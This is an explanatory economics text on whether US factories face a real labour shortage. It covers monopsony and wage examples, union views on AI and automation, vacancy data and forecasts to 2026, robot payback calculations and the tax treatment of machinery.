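Economists at Cato use Vance's shipbuilding example to argue against protection. Since 1920 the Jones Act has required ships carrying goods between American ports to be American-built. A century of protection has left the country building very few commercial ships, at several times the price of Asian ones. Defenders of the law reply that without it there might be no American shipyards at all. A country can buy ships from Japan and South Korea in peacetime, but in a long war near their coasts it might be unable to replace lost ships, and it can't stockpile trained shipbuilders.

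## The case for better pay and a worker's say over machines

Robots, guest workers and imports all let a rich country get more goods without raising the pay of its own factory workers. Many unions and labour economists think a firm that cannot fill a job at the wage it advertises should raise the wage, train people or improve the job before turning to these alternatives. In their view, firms often complain of a shortage because they are reluctant to do so. They also want workers to have a say in which machines firms develop and buy.

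### Pay as the cure

The labour researcher Hal Salzman, quoted by the think tank Michigan Future (2014), compared employers who cannot find workers at the wage they want to pay with a shopper who cannot find a half-priced TV. He doubted that either faced a shortage. He gave petroleum engineers as an example of a real shortage. Oil exploration grew faster than the supply of engineers, so employers raised pay, more people entered the profession and the shortage ended.

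Writing for CEPR, a Washington think tank, the economist Dean Baker made a similar point about factories after several years in which manufacturing wages had risen more slowly than average. He argued that workers with the right skills existed but worked for other firms, and that an employer could attract them by paying more. Dollars & Sense's *Better Wages and Working Conditions* (2025) gives the same answer to a manufacturing executive who complained of getting one qualified applicant for every 20 job postings.

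Free-market writers often agree with the left that better pay helps fill jobs. The economics website Econlib, for example, discusses a farmer who could find part-time help only by offering free accommodation, which amounts to a pay rise. Better shifts or a cooler workshop can attract people in the same way.

Erica Groshen, a former head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, applied the argument to the whole economy in an interview with Marketplace (2023). She said employers were not offering enough to bring people back to work. The median American worker's pay had barely risen in about 50 years after inflation, so she thought the recent increases might simply be making up for that.

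### Why a plant might leave jobs empty

A plant may leave its pay offer unchanged even when higher pay would attract workers it could still employ at a profit. Many labour economists explain this by monopsony power, an employer's power to set wages. A firm has some of this power if it could cut pay by a penny an hour without losing all its staff. Econlib (2017) argues that this power is central to complaints about labour shortages.

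An employer has the most power to hold down pay when it is the only large one in town. NBER's *Monopsony Power in Labor Markets* describes two other sources of this power. Looking for a job is hard, partly because people hear about many vacancies only through friends, and workers value the same job differently. In IMF's *Labor Market Models Paint an Incomplete Picture* (2024), the economist Suresh Naidu includes short commutes, friendly colleagues and respectful managers among the things that keep people in a job. An employer can pay less to people who would hate to give these up.

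The plant in the earlier example could hire 80 assemblers at $22 an hour or 100 at $27, and had to pay everyone the same rate. Suppose it could hire only 60 at $17, and that each assembler adds $42 an hour to the plant's income after the cost of materials.

| Hourly wage | Assemblers hired | Value they add per hour | Wage bill per hour | Left for the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60 | $2,520 | $1,020 | $1,500 |
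| $22 | 80 | $3,360 | $1,760 | $1,600 |
| $27 | 100 | $4,200 | $2,700 | $1,500 |

The plant makes the most profit by paying $22 an hour. It advertises 20 more jobs at that wage because each new worker would bring in $42 an hour, $20 more than they cost. Twenty people would take the jobs for $27, but the plant would have to raise everyone's pay to that level. This would add $940 an hour to the wage bill and only $840 to income, so the jobs stay empty.

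Suppose a union contract or a minimum wage requires the plant to pay everyone $27. Each extra assembler then costs only $27, because the existing staff must be paid that rate too. The plant fills all 100 jobs, and its surplus falls by just $100 an hour. A higher wage can therefore increase employment if the employer has enough power over pay. If the required wage were above $42, the plant would lose money on every assembler and have no reason to employ any.

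There is evidence that many American factories pay workers well below the value they add. In *Monopsony in the US Labor Market*, Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein (2022) estimated that the average factory worker earns 65 cents of each extra dollar they generate. In the example, the assemblers earn about 52 cents.

Researchers disagree about how this gap has changed. Yeh and colleagues found that it narrowed between the late 1970s and the early 2000s, then widened sharply. Kirov and Traina (2023), in *Labor Market Power and Technological Change in US Manufacturing*, found no gap in 1972 but found that by 2014 workers added twice what they earned. The value of an extra worker had grown faster, while wages had not slowed down. The gap's growth was associated with information technology and automation, and was no greater where fewer employers came to dominate the labour market.

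No one can directly observe how much an extra worker adds, so both teams inferred it from statistical models of factory production. The trends they found conflict, which is a reason to treat the exact figures with caution. The estimates also can't show how many vacancies would disappear if factories paid more.

### From shortages to subsidies

A plant with 20 empty jobs can ask the government to subsidize machines. Suppose a machine could do one assembler's work for $45 an hour. The plant wouldn't buy it, since the work is worth only $42 an hour. A subsidy covering a tenth of the cost would make the machine worth buying, because the plant would then pay only $40.50. Taxpayers would be helping to pay $45 an hour for work that someone would have done for $27.

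The plant could also ask for 20 guest workers at $22 an hour. They would increase its surplus by $400 an hour, and it would not need to raise anyone's pay. The Week's *Labor shortages are good* argues that presenting immigration as the cure for shortages suggests that everyone must put up with low pay. It also calls this demeaning to immigrants, who are praised only for not demanding better treatment.

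This argument is compatible with some immigration and some subsidies. A government could admit workers on the condition that employers pay them $27 and let them change jobs. The research on American farms after the 1960s suggests that keeping migrants out doesn't guarantee higher pay.

### Can factories afford it?

Employers reply that higher wages can price a plant out of world markets. The table leaves out the cost of buildings, machinery and loans. If those costs came to $1,550 an hour, the plant would make $50 an hour at a wage of $22 and lose $50 an hour at a wage of $27.

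Manufacturing Success, a website for manufacturers, describes a typical employer's objection that raising starting pay from $14 to $18 would reduce profit by 3% and might not solve the problem. Other local jobs were paying $17 to $20 at the time. If the employer meant that profit would fall from $100 to $97, the cost of trying seems modest. But if they meant that the profit margin would fall by three percentage points, a firm with a 6% margin would lose half its profit.

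Supporters of higher pay can answer that firms recover part of the cost. Better-paid workers are less likely to leave, so the firm spends less on recruitment and training. Some firms can also raise their prices a little, as the Bank of America figures suggested. Mother Jones (2014) conceded that manufacturers might be unable to compete at higher wages. In that case, labour is too expensive for them rather than scarce. A government might still decide to help them, but it would be subsidising plants that can't afford the market wage.

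Offering better pay does little for a factory whose foreign competitors set the price of its product. If the factory has no spare profit, it can afford higher pay only by producing more per worker, which will often mean buying machines.

Employers also argue that retirements are shrinking the pool of workers whatever the wage. In the 2023 debate at Brookings, the journalist Matt Yglesias made this point about care for the elderly. Higher wages could attract more carers, but these people would have to stop doing something else. If the number of old people rises, the same standard of care takes more workers, and higher pay can't increase the total number of workers.

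The labour side answers that better pay would draw some people who aren't working into jobs. It would also move others to jobs in which they produce more, so the country could gain even without more workers. ADP, a payroll company, rejects the idea that competition for workers merely redistributes income.

However, some useful services, such as kindergartens and care homes, could lose staff. The ifo Institute (2023), a German economic research institute, responds to this fear by arguing that governments largely determine pay in these sectors and should make sure it is high enough. Even so, a country with fewer workers and no immigrants or new machines will eventually have to give something up. Supporters of higher pay would let wages determine which jobs go undone.

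### Technology as a choice

Higher pay also gives firms a stronger reason to automate, so its supporters need a position on automation. Many draw on *Power and Progress* (2023), a history of technology in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that people choose which technologies to develop and that workers should have more say in that choice.

In the Brookings debate, Johnson rejected the idea that technology simply arrives and eventually benefits everyone. He dated the start of British industrialisation to a silk mill near Derby in the 1720s, but small children were still pushing carts of coal underground in the 1840s. Conditions improved in the second half of the 19th century, when more people could vote and trade unions grew stronger.

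Johnson accepts that automation destroys some jobs but doesn't want to stop it. He thinks the most important issue for workers is whether a technology also creates new tasks. In the early 1900s, American craftsmen made about 3,500 cars a year. By the end of the 1920s, after Henry Ford introduced the electrified assembly line, the industry was making about 3 million a year and employing 400,000 people, most of them in tasks that nobody had done before.

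Other automation brings only "so-so" gains. If a machine does for $26 an hour what a worker did for $27, the worker loses a job to save the firm $1 an hour. The change adds very little output to pay for new jobs or higher wages elsewhere.

Acemoglu and Johnson have since developed the argument with the economist David Autor. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) defines a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. The paper illustrates this with imaginary AI tools for aircraft maintenance. One shows an untrained person which screw to turn, so airlines no longer need to pay for a mechanic's knowledge. Another helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults and learn faster.

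The three economists distinguish five kinds of technology. One makes workers better at their current tasks, another improves existing machines, and a third lets less expert workers do what only experts did before. Each of these can raise or lower pay. The fourth kind, automation, takes tasks away from workers. The fifth creates new tasks, and it is the only kind that is clearly good for workers by the economists' definition. They cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940.

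New tasks may not help the people whose old tasks disappear. Since 1980, automation has removed many production and clerical jobs, while much of the new work has been in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often require a degree. Between 1981 and 2016, workers' share of the value produced in US manufacturing fell from 74% to 46%, a decline that Acemoglu and colleagues link to automation. A smaller share doesn't by itself mean that wages fell, since workers can still earn more if the total grows enough.

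### Why firms might choose the wrong machines

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a firm may choose a technology that cuts the pay of workers who earn more than they could elsewhere, even if another technology would be more productive.

Suppose a welder earns $40 an hour and could earn $28 at another firm, and a machine can do the welding for $35 an hour. Replacing the welder saves the firm $5 an hour, which goes to its shareholders, while the welder loses $12 an hour by moving to the other job. If the welder's work there is also worth $28 an hour, the country is using a $35 machine to free labour worth $28, so it loses $7 an hour.

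The welder may also be underpaid in the monopsony sense, adding $60 an hour but earning $40, though $40 is still more than they could get elsewhere. If a union wins them a rise, their employer has even more reason to replace them with a machine. Acemoglu and colleagues note that managers may automate partly to weaken a union, which helps explain why unions want to negotiate over machines as well as pay.

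The economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone knows what "pro-worker AI" is. Acemoglu and colleagues' own examples can be hard to classify. Schneider Electric, an electrical-equipment company, has an AI assistant that helps electricians and engineers find faults in machinery. It reportedly halved the time engineers spent on maintenance reports, but there are no data on its effect on wages. By making technical work easier, it could also expose experienced staff to more competition. Other software could support workers or monitor them more closely, depending on how an employer uses it.

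An audience member at the Brookings debate raised another common objection, that officials can't know which technologies a country will need in ten years. Johnson answered that he wasn't proposing central planning. He wanted stronger unions and regulators to balance the power of large companies, and public research money to encourage useful inventions. Governments have influenced technology this way before. He said the US military and space programme bought most of the semiconductors made in the 1960s, and that subsidies had more recently helped make solar and wind power much cheaper.

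Foreign competition is a harder problem. A country may be able to influence what its researchers invent, but a factory has less choice if its Chinese competitors have already adopted a cheaper labour-saving machine. Johnson acknowledged that mentioning China in Washington usually ends any discussion of regulating technology.

### What unions want

Most American union leaders want to set terms for new technology, and only some of their statements call for stopping it. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, calls for employers to negotiate with workers before introducing new systems. It wants advance notice, income support and proper retraining for workers whose jobs disappear. It also wants workers involved from the start in publicly funded AI research, arguing that they know the daily work better than a distant engineer. It says AI should "augment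 and improve job quality" and not push millions of people out of work.

The Stand's *Claiming workers’ seat at the AI table* (2025) contrasts this approach with that of the Luddites, English textile workers who wrecked machines in the 19th century. Smashing machinery didn't keep it out of the factories, and the article raises the question of what the workers might have gained if they had been able to negotiate.

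Others are more hostile. At an April 2026 press conference, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler called the race to advance AI without protections "reckless and dangerous" (Axios, *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, who appeared with the union leaders, has introduced a bill to stop or slow construction of AI data centres.

Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers (UAW), told the union's convention in June 2026 that AI and humanoid robots were a "profound threat", according to the Miami Herald's *UAW's Shawn Fain warns of AI threat*. He said workers were producing far more without being paid for it, and that if AI continued to contribute to this, "it has to be stopped". But he also said that in a just society, workers who create more value see more of the benefit. He didn't set out specific bargaining demands. Kirov and Traina found that workers' value to factories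 outgrew their wages, which supports part of his complaint, though their data end in 2014.

Carmakers say they need robots to compete with Chinese firms, and that higher productivity protects investment in their plants. Carscoops' *The UAW Says AI Robots Are Coming For Auto Jobs* (2026) reports that General Motors has about 50 cobots at its Factory ZERO in Detroit, and had recently laid off more than 1,000 workers involved in making electric vehicles. GM says the cobots improve safety and efficiency and still need people to work with them. The layoffs make it harder to persuade workers that automation will protect their jobs, though they don't show that the cobots replaced anyone.

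A union with a say over machines bargains for people who already have jobs, so it might resist a machine that would lower prices for customers or create work at another firm. But its members would suffer badly if their plant closed, so they have a strong reason to accept machines that would actually keep it open.

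## Is factory labour really scarce?

Employers and unions interpret the same unfilled jobs in opposite ways, and a count of vacancies can't show who is right. In a real shortage, vacancies should also take longer to fill, factory wages should rise faster than wages elsewhere, existing staff should work longer hours, and plants should lose orders because they lack workers. US statistics up to the autumn of 2026 show some of these effects, but little sign of faster wage growth.

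### Vacancies, hires and quits

US manufacturers have more vacancies than they did a year ago but far fewer than in 2022. They had 746,000 openings in October 2022, according to *Manufacturing Job Openings Fall* by the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), an industry lobby. By October 2025 the number had fallen to 410,000, according to NAM's *Durable Goods Lead Increase in Manufacturing Job Openings*. It then rose to 576,000 in July 2026 and slipped to 522,000 in August, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings* (2026).

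Factories don't have an unusually high share of unfilled jobs. In July the openings rate (openings as a share of filled and unfilled jobs) was 4.4% in both manufacturing and the whole economy, according to NAM's *Manufacturing Job Openings Rise Sharply, Led by Durable Goods Demand*. The rate was higher, at 5.2%, for makers of durable goods such as cars and machinery.

But factories do fill their posts more slowly than employers in general. Dividing openings by monthly hires roughly shows how long vacancies stay open. NAM's figures imply that factories hired about 290,000 people in July, so their openings amounted to two months of hiring, compared with about 1.5 months a year earlier and 1.4 months in the economy as a whole. This fits a shortage, though vacancies also last longer when employers become choosier or advertise jobs they are in no hurry to fill.

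When workers are scarce, employers poach them from one another and more people quit. In July, factory quits fell by 11,000, and factory workers remained less likely to quit than other workers.

Employers could also hire unemployed people who last worked in manufacturing. There were 497,000 of them in August, down from 555,000 a year earlier, according to figures reported by Manufacturing Dive, a trade publication. The August figure is almost one person for every opening, although many of them may live in the wrong place or have the wrong skills.

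U.S. factories managed to add 117,000 jobs between December 2025 and November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The economist Menzie Chinn is doubtful. In *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?* (2026), he notes that the payroll company ADP's figures for factory jobs are essentially flat, and that even the official figures show very little recovery among blue-collar workers.

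### Hours, pay and lost orders

The average factory week was 40.5 hours in November 2026, about 0.4 hours longer than a year before, and overtime had risen from 2.9 hours to 3.2. Across the industry, the longer week provides as much labour as about 125,000 extra workers. Plants short of staff would lengthen the week, but so would plants at the start of an upturn, when managers are not yet sure enough of demand to hire. By August 2026 manufacturing activity had grown for eight months in a row.

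Pay is weaker evidence of a shortage. Factory production workers earned $29.49 an hour in December 2025, 4.2% more than a year earlier, according to Plant Services' *Jobs report*. Average pay for all private-sector employees rose by 3.8%. The gap of 0.4 percentage points is small for an industry that complains of a severe shortage.

Factory production workers' pay then rose by another 2.1% in four months, to $30.10 in April 2026. Longer hours may explain some of this apparent acceleration, because the average includes overtime pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' profile of manufacturing gives a measure that leaves out overtime premiums and holds the mix of jobs constant. By that measure, factory wage growth slowed from 3.6% in the year to mid-2025 to 3.3% in the year to March 2026.

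Factories also pay less than average. The average private-sector production or non-supervisory worker earned $31.76 an hour in December 2025, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, and factories paid about 7% less. In the 1980s they paid more than the average. An employer that pays less than others and raises pay at about the same rate can expect trouble recruiting.

In *Reshoring's Bottleneck*, Tutino, a research intern at CSIS, reports that 20.6% of US manufacturing plants ran below full capacity in 2024 because of shortages of labour or skills. Most plants either ran at capacity or fell short for another reason, such as too few orders.

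The *2026 USA Reshoring Survey* covered 249 manufacturers, of which 118 sell finished products under their own names and 131 make goods or parts under contract for other firms. Among the contract manufacturers, 94% said price was the main reason they lost orders to imports. This is a complaint about labour and other costs rather than a shortage of workers, and higher wages would raise those costs further.

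Neither publisher of the survey is neutral. One is Moser's Reshoring Initiative, which campaigns for domestic production, and the other is Regions Recruiting, a firm that finds staff for manufacturers. Companies interested in reshoring were probably also more likely to respond to it.

### The wider labour market

Total US employment fell by 6,000 in November 2026, and the unemployment rate was 4.0%. Employers were hiring few people and laying off few. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that the hiring rate in October was 3.4% and the layoff rate was 1%, near its historic low. Job openings rose that month, but finance and professional services accounted for much of the increase.

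Unemployment is low, at 4.0%, so factories can't count on having many applicants. The rate fell from 4.4% to 3.8% in a year among people who finished high school but did not attend college, a group from which factories recruit many of their operators. The number of people working or looking for work also fell, by about a million, partly because of lower net migration and perhaps partly because statisticians updated their population estimates.

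There is still some spare labour. Another 5.5 million people wanted a job but were not looking for one or could not start, and 4.5 million worked part-time because they could not get full-time hours. Pay growth normally rises when employers compete hard for workers, but in the private sector it slowed from 3.8% in the year to December 2025 to 3.0% in the year to November 2026.

### The forecast of 2 million unfilled jobs

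The best-known evidence for a long-term shortage is a forecast by the consultancy Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute, the workforce and education arm of the National Association of Manufacturers. In 2024 they estimated that US factories would need to fill 3.8 million jobs by 2033 and that 1.9 million of them could stay empty.

Most of the 3.8 million jobs already exist, although Tutino describes them as "being created". Deloitte expected about 2.8 million openings to come from retirements, 760,000 from growth in the industry and 230,000 from recent laws and investments. Replacing people who leave can create many openings even in a shrinking occupation. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 188,600 openings a year for assemblers and fabricators between 2022 and 2032, even though it expected the number of these workers to fall.

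Factories hired an average of about 291,000 people a month in the first four months of 2026. At that pace, they would make the 3.8 million hires forecast for the next ten years in about 13 months. Many of those recruits come from other factories, which then have to replace them, so current hiring and the forecast aren't directly comparable. Retirement is harder on the industry because it removes a worker altogether. Even so, 3.8 million hires over ten years would not be extraordinary.

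The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumption that half the jobs will stay empty. Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute said this would happen if manufacturers failed to attract more applicants and close the skills gap. They did not say what wage the empty jobs would pay. A plant could respond to a retirement by offering $5 an hour more, buying a machine or importing the part, and any of these would eliminate the predicted vacancy.

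The forecast also requires about 990,000 additional jobs over a decade, or 99,000 a year. The official gain in 2026 is roughly in line with that rate, but it followed three years of decline.

Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute have made similar forecasts since 2015:

| Published | Period | Jobs to fill | Jobs expected to stay empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2015–2025 | 3.5 million | 2.0 million |
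| 2018 | 2018–2028 | 4.6 million | 2.4 million |
| 2021 | to 2030 | 4.0 million | 2.1 million |
| 2024 | 2024–2033 | 3.8 million | 1.9 million |

The period covered by the 2015 forecast has ended, and manufacturers had 410,000 openings in October 2025, about a fifth of the number predicted. Vacancy counts could understate the shortage, since a plant that gives up on finding a welder may cancel the post. But factories also cut 94,000 jobs in 2025, and they should have kept the staff they had if a lack of workers had been keeping them from filling hundreds of thousands of jobs.

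An earlier figure also looks too high. In 2011 Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute estimated that 600,000 factory jobs were empty because applicants lacked skills, more than twice the official count of factory openings. The economists Andrew Weaver and Paul Osterman later surveyed manufacturing plants and found that about three-quarters had no production vacancies lasting three months or more (*Skill Demands and Mismatch in U.S. Manufacturing*, 2017).

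### Shipyards

The case for a labour shortage is stronger in shipbuilding. Tutino reports that the industry will need 250,000 more workers over the next decade to meet military and commercial demand. The Navy's shipbuilding budget has nearly doubled in 20 years, yet its fleet has not grown. Tutino attributes the Navy's failure to reach its goal of 381 ships mainly to a lack of skilled labour.

American ship and boat builders employed only about 150,000 people in the mid-2020s, so the figure of 250,000 is probably the total number of people shipyards and their suppliers would have to hire, including replacements for those who leave. If so, the number depends heavily on how long recruits stay. Navy officials told Congress in 2025 that more than half the recruits to some critical trades left within a year. A yard that loses half its recruits in the first year must hire 200 people to keep 100,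 but would need to hire only 125 if it lost a fifth.

The Navy can influence shipyard wages because it is the yards' main customer. It could pay enough for its ships to cover higher wages, and foreign competitors could not undercut the yards, since US law generally requires American yards to build the Navy's ships. But higher pay would not immediately produce experienced welders and pipefitters, and the yards could be short of them for several years at almost any wage.

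### Operators, machinists and technicians

Training times differ, which is a reason to judge each occupation separately. The table shows 2025 employment and median pay for four common factory occupations, taken from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' profile.

| Occupation | Employees in manufacturing | Median hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Production helpers | 117,470 | $18.92 |
| Team assemblers | 1,074,240 | $22.19 |
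| Inspectors and testers | 382,920 | $23.69 |
| Machinists | 241,490 | $28.14 |

A new assembler can often learn the job in weeks or months, so a plant that can't find assemblers at $22 an hour can draw people from warehouses or shops fairly quickly by paying more. A long-lasting vacancy is therefore weak evidence that nobody could do the job. Tutino notes that only 14% of Generation Z say they would consider industrial work, and attributes this to its outdated image. She says manufacturing workers earned an average of $106,691 in 2024. That figure must include benefits, because average factory pay in April 2026 was only about $77,000 a year. A typical assembler earned $46,140 in 2025, so young people's view of these jobs may be quite accurate.

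Machinists, who cut metal parts to precise dimensions, often need several years of training. In the reshoring survey, 66% of respondents said that hiring technicians, including machinists and welders, was very difficult or had reached crisis level. The manufacturers were responding mainly through vocational schools (61%), training their own staff (58%) and community colleges (51%). Yet machinists earned an average of $28.15 an hour in 2025, less than the average production or non-supervisory worker in the private sector. Employers may well face a shortage of machinists at that wage, but they have not yet raised pay as they would for an essential skill.

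Maintenance technicians matter most for automation. In the same survey, 60% of respondents reported severe difficulty hiring them, which fits the labour-shortage index that Davies cites. These technicians need to understand mechanical parts, electrical circuits and software, and employers in other industries want the same skills.

Zitz (2026) argues in *Automation And Robotics Will Not Solve Your Workforce Problem* that automation moves the shortage from operators to technicians, trainers and automation specialists. If a plant replaces 20 operators with robots that need two technicians, it has 18 fewer jobs to fill, but a fault may stop the whole line if the plant can't find those technicians. The plant could have filled the operator jobs by raising pay, whereas the technician jobs might take years to fill.

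### Countries with shrinking workforces

More than a quarter of US manufacturing workers are eligible for retirement, according to Tutino. Ageing has gone further in several other industrial countries, where the working-age population is already falling. This makes labour scarcer, and higher pay in one industry can't fix that. The effect on factories also depends on how many people choose to work and how much manufacturers want to produce.

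Japan had about 87 million people aged 15 to 64 in 1995 and fewer than 74 million in 2024. Employment still rose, from about 65 million to a record of nearly 68 million, because many more women and older people took jobs. The pool of women and older people who could still join them is now much smaller. Unemployment is about 2.5%, and Japanese unions won average pay rises of more than 5% in both 2024 and 2025, the largest in over 30 years. American factories have mostly not seen this kind of wage growth.

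South Korea's decline will be faster. Its statistics office projected in 2023 that the population aged 15 to 64 would fall from 36.7 million in 2022 to 16.6 million in 2072. Today, small plants struggle to recruit young Koreans, but large manufacturers, which pay far more, attract plenty of applicants.

Germany had 51.4 million people aged 20 to 66 in 2021. Its statistics office expected the number to fall by 1.6 to 4.8 million by the mid-2030s, depending mainly on immigration. For now, weak demand is a bigger constraint than a shortage of workers for many German factories. Industrial firms cut more than 100,000 jobs in the year to mid-2025, while many employers still complained that they could not find skilled workers.

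China had 858 million people aged 16 to 59 at the end of 2024, about 7 million fewer than a year earlier. Chinese officials had forecast that ten important manufacturing industries would be short of nearly 30 million skilled workers by 2025. In August 2025, almost 19% of 16- to 24-year-olds in the urban labour force, excluding students, were unemployed. Many were graduates who did not want factory work, so factories complained of a shortage even though China had a surplus of young job-seekers.

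## When does a robot cost less than a worker?

A plant that can't find an assembler at $22 an hour can raise the wage, leave the job unfilled or buy a robot. The cost of a robot is harder to work out than a wage, because the arm is only part of what the plant has to buy, and the plant spends most of the money before the robot makes anything.

### What a plant pays for

North American companies paid about $68,000 for the average robot in 2025, excluding cheaper cobots, judging by A3's order figures. Import prices seem to be much lower. The United States imported $707 million worth of robots in 2024 and installed roughly 34,000, which works out at about $20,000 each if nearly all were imported. Distributors' margins and equipment added in the United States probably explain some of the difference.

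A robot arm needs a gripper or a tool, a feeder or conveyor that brings parts to the right place, sensors to find them, and a fence or scanner that stops the arm when someone comes too close. An engineer has to design the layout, program the movements and test them, and production often stops while this happens. The table shows how an installation might cost $250,000. Only the price of the arm comes from market data, and the other amounts are illustrative.

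| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Arm and controller | $68,000 |
| Gripper and tools | $17,000 |
| Cameras and other sensors | $20,000 |
| Safety equipment | $20,000 |
| Conveyors, feeders and fixtures | $35,000 |
| Design and installation by an integrator | $50,000 |
| Programming and testing | $25,000 |
| Lost production and staff training | $15,000 |
| **Total** | **$250,000** |

A cobot that loads a single machine could cost far less than a line that welds car bodies, which costs millions. Even a cobot may need a fence if it holds a blade.

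The robot also needs upkeep, which includes technicians' time, spare parts, electricity and software licences. Suppose this costs $20,000 a year.

### User cost and payback

The user cost of a machine is the yearly cost of having it, counting interest, wear, upkeep and taxes. It is the machine's equivalent of a wage. Leaving taxes aside for now, if the robot lasts 10 years and the interest rate is 8%, the yearly payment that covers both interest and the loss of the machine's value is:

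$250,000 × 0.08 ÷ (1 − 1.08⁻¹⁰) ≈ $37,300

Adding $20,000 for upkeep gives a user cost of about $57,300. The interest counts even if the firm pays in cash, because it could have earned a return on the money elsewhere.

Suppose the robot takes over three-quarters of one worker's job on each shift, leaving a person to load parts and deal with faults. A worker costs the plant $65,000 a year, which is roughly the median assembler's pay plus 40% for benefits and payroll taxes. Over two shifts, the robot does the work of 1.5 workers, which saves $97,500 a year.

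After upkeep, the robot saves $77,500 a year on two shifts, so its payback period is $250,000 ÷ $77,500, or about 3.2 years.

| Use of the robot | Cost of a worker | Labour saved per year | Gain or loss after user cost | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three shifts | $65,000 | $146,250 | +$89,000 | 2.0 years |
| Two shifts | $65,000 | $97,500 | +$40,200 | 3.2 years |
| One shift | $65,000 | $48,750 | −$8,500 | 8.7 years |
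| Two shifts | $15,000 | $22,500 | −$34,800 | 100 years |

The one-shift robot pays back its price before it wears out but still loses money once interest is counted, which the payback period ignores. The measure can also lead firms to reject good investments. A firm that requires payback within two years would turn down the two-shift robot, although it would earn about 28% a year. Managers may still have good reasons to want a quick payback, because they don't know whether customers will want the same product in five years, and much of the money spent on fixtures and programming is lost if the product changes.

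### Hours, batches and wages

The plant owes the $37,300 whether or not the robot is working, so the robot's profitability depends heavily on how many hours it runs. The table uses the same upkeep cost for any number of shifts. If running the robot on one shift halved its upkeep, it would make a profit of about $1,500 a year. The one-shift robot is therefore close to breaking even, and a slightly cheaper installation or a slightly higher wage would justify it.

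A robot also loses hours when it switches between products. Suppose someone needs two hours to change the gripper, load a new program and check the first parts, while a person doing the work by hand might switch between the same two products in a few minutes. If each batch keeps the robot busy for 78 hours, changeovers take up 2.5% of its time. If each batch takes only two hours, the robot is idle half the time, and running it for two shifts saves no more than running it for one shift without interruptions. It needs batches of nearly three hours to break even.

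Each new product also adds a fixed cost. If programming the robot for a part takes $2,000 of an engineer's time, that adds two cents to each part in a run of 100,000 and $20 to each part in a run of 100. AI may reduce this cost by letting robots adapt to new parts with less programming.

The two-shift robot breaks even when a worker costs about $38,000 a year, and the one-shift robot when a worker costs about $76,000. The same machine can therefore save money in Ohio but lose money in a country where workers cost $15,000. Installations may also be cheaper abroad, though. At $15,000 a worker, a two-shift robot would be worth buying if the whole installation cost less than about $98,000 and upkeep fell in proportion. Low prices and subsidies could therefore justify many robots in China at wages that wouldn't justify them at American prices.

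Automating the task doesn't necessarily make the American plant competitive. Doing this work by hand costs $97,500 in the United States and $22,500 in the low-wage country, a gap of $75,000. The robot narrows the gap to about $35,000, and the American plant would have to make up that difference through lower transport costs, better quality or faster delivery.

### Small plants and scarce technicians

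Small plants often make many products in short runs and work one shift, so a robot saves them less, and it may also cost them more. A carmaker that needs 20 identical installations can pay for the $50,000 design once, which would reduce the cost of each from $250,000 to about $202,500. A workshop that needs only one pays the full $250,000. If its bank also charges 15% interest because the loan is risky, the robot's user cost rises to about $70,000.

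Small firms can avoid part of the problem by buying a simple cobot, renting one, or automating a step that all their products share, such as stacking boxes.

The shortage of technicians makes robots more expensive for plants of any size. Suppose integrators and programmers raise their prices by a third, upkeep rises to $26,000, and the robot spends a fifth of its time waiting for repairs. The yearly gain from a robot working two shifts then falls from about $40,000 to $11,000, and the payback period lengthens from 3.2 to 5.3 years. These figures exclude the cost of faults that stop the rest of the line.

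In *Foreign Owned. Domestic Based. Who Leads The Plant's Automation?*, Safir (2026) warns foreign manufacturers that expensive equipment in their American plants will underperform if managers can't recruit and keep technicians and controls engineers. Siemens, which sells factory automation, has promised to train 200,000 electricians and manufacturing experts in the United States by 2030. A plant can also train its own operators to fix common faults.

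### Taxes on workers and machines

Governments tax work mainly through income and payroll taxes, and machines through taxes on the profits they earn. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argued that the American system favours machines and has led firms to automate too much. Brookings' summary of their conference draft, *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020), puts the effective tax rate at more than 28.5% on labour and about 5% on equipment and software. Congress had reduced the rate on equipment by letting firms deduct its cost from taxable profits sooner.

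Suppose taxes take 25% of the $65,000 that a worker costs, leaving the worker $48,750. An employer will buy a machine that does the whole job for $57,000 because it saves $8,000. If the worker then can't find another job, the country is spending $57,000 on work that a person would have done for $48,750 or less. The employer saves money only because the government loses $16,250 in taxes.

The result is different if the worker soon finds another job that is worth as much. The government then collects taxes from the new job, and the country has the output of both the worker and the machine. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* makes this objection, noting that supermarket staff can do other productive work once customers scan their own shopping. The bias in the tax system therefore does less harm where labour is scarce, because other employers want the workers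 whom machines replace.

Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that the best mix of taxes would raise employment by 4.02% and labour's share of income by 0.78 percentage points. Their conference draft gave higher figures of 6.5% and 1.1 points. They would rather remove the tax advantage than let officials decide which machines firms may buy. They also accept that better machines for already automated tasks can help workers.

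The estimates in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* depend on how much investment would fall if the government taxed it more. In his discussion of the paper, the economist Eric Zwick (2020) questioned its assumption that the elasticity of capital supply is 0.67, meaning that a 1% rise in the return on capital increases its supply by 0.67%. An earlier study had put the elasticity between 6 and 14. If investors are that sensitive, higher taxes on machines would reduce investment much more than the paper assumes, and workers would have less equipment. It is easier to establish that the tax code favours automation than to estimate how many jobs are lost as a result.

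### What the 2025 tax law changed

In July 2025, Congress increased the tax advantage for machines. Firms can now deduct the full cost of machinery in the first year if they acquired it after 19 January 2025, according to Manufacturing Dive. The previous law set the immediate deduction at 40% for 2025, 20% for 2026 and zero from 2027, and firms had to deduct the rest over several years.

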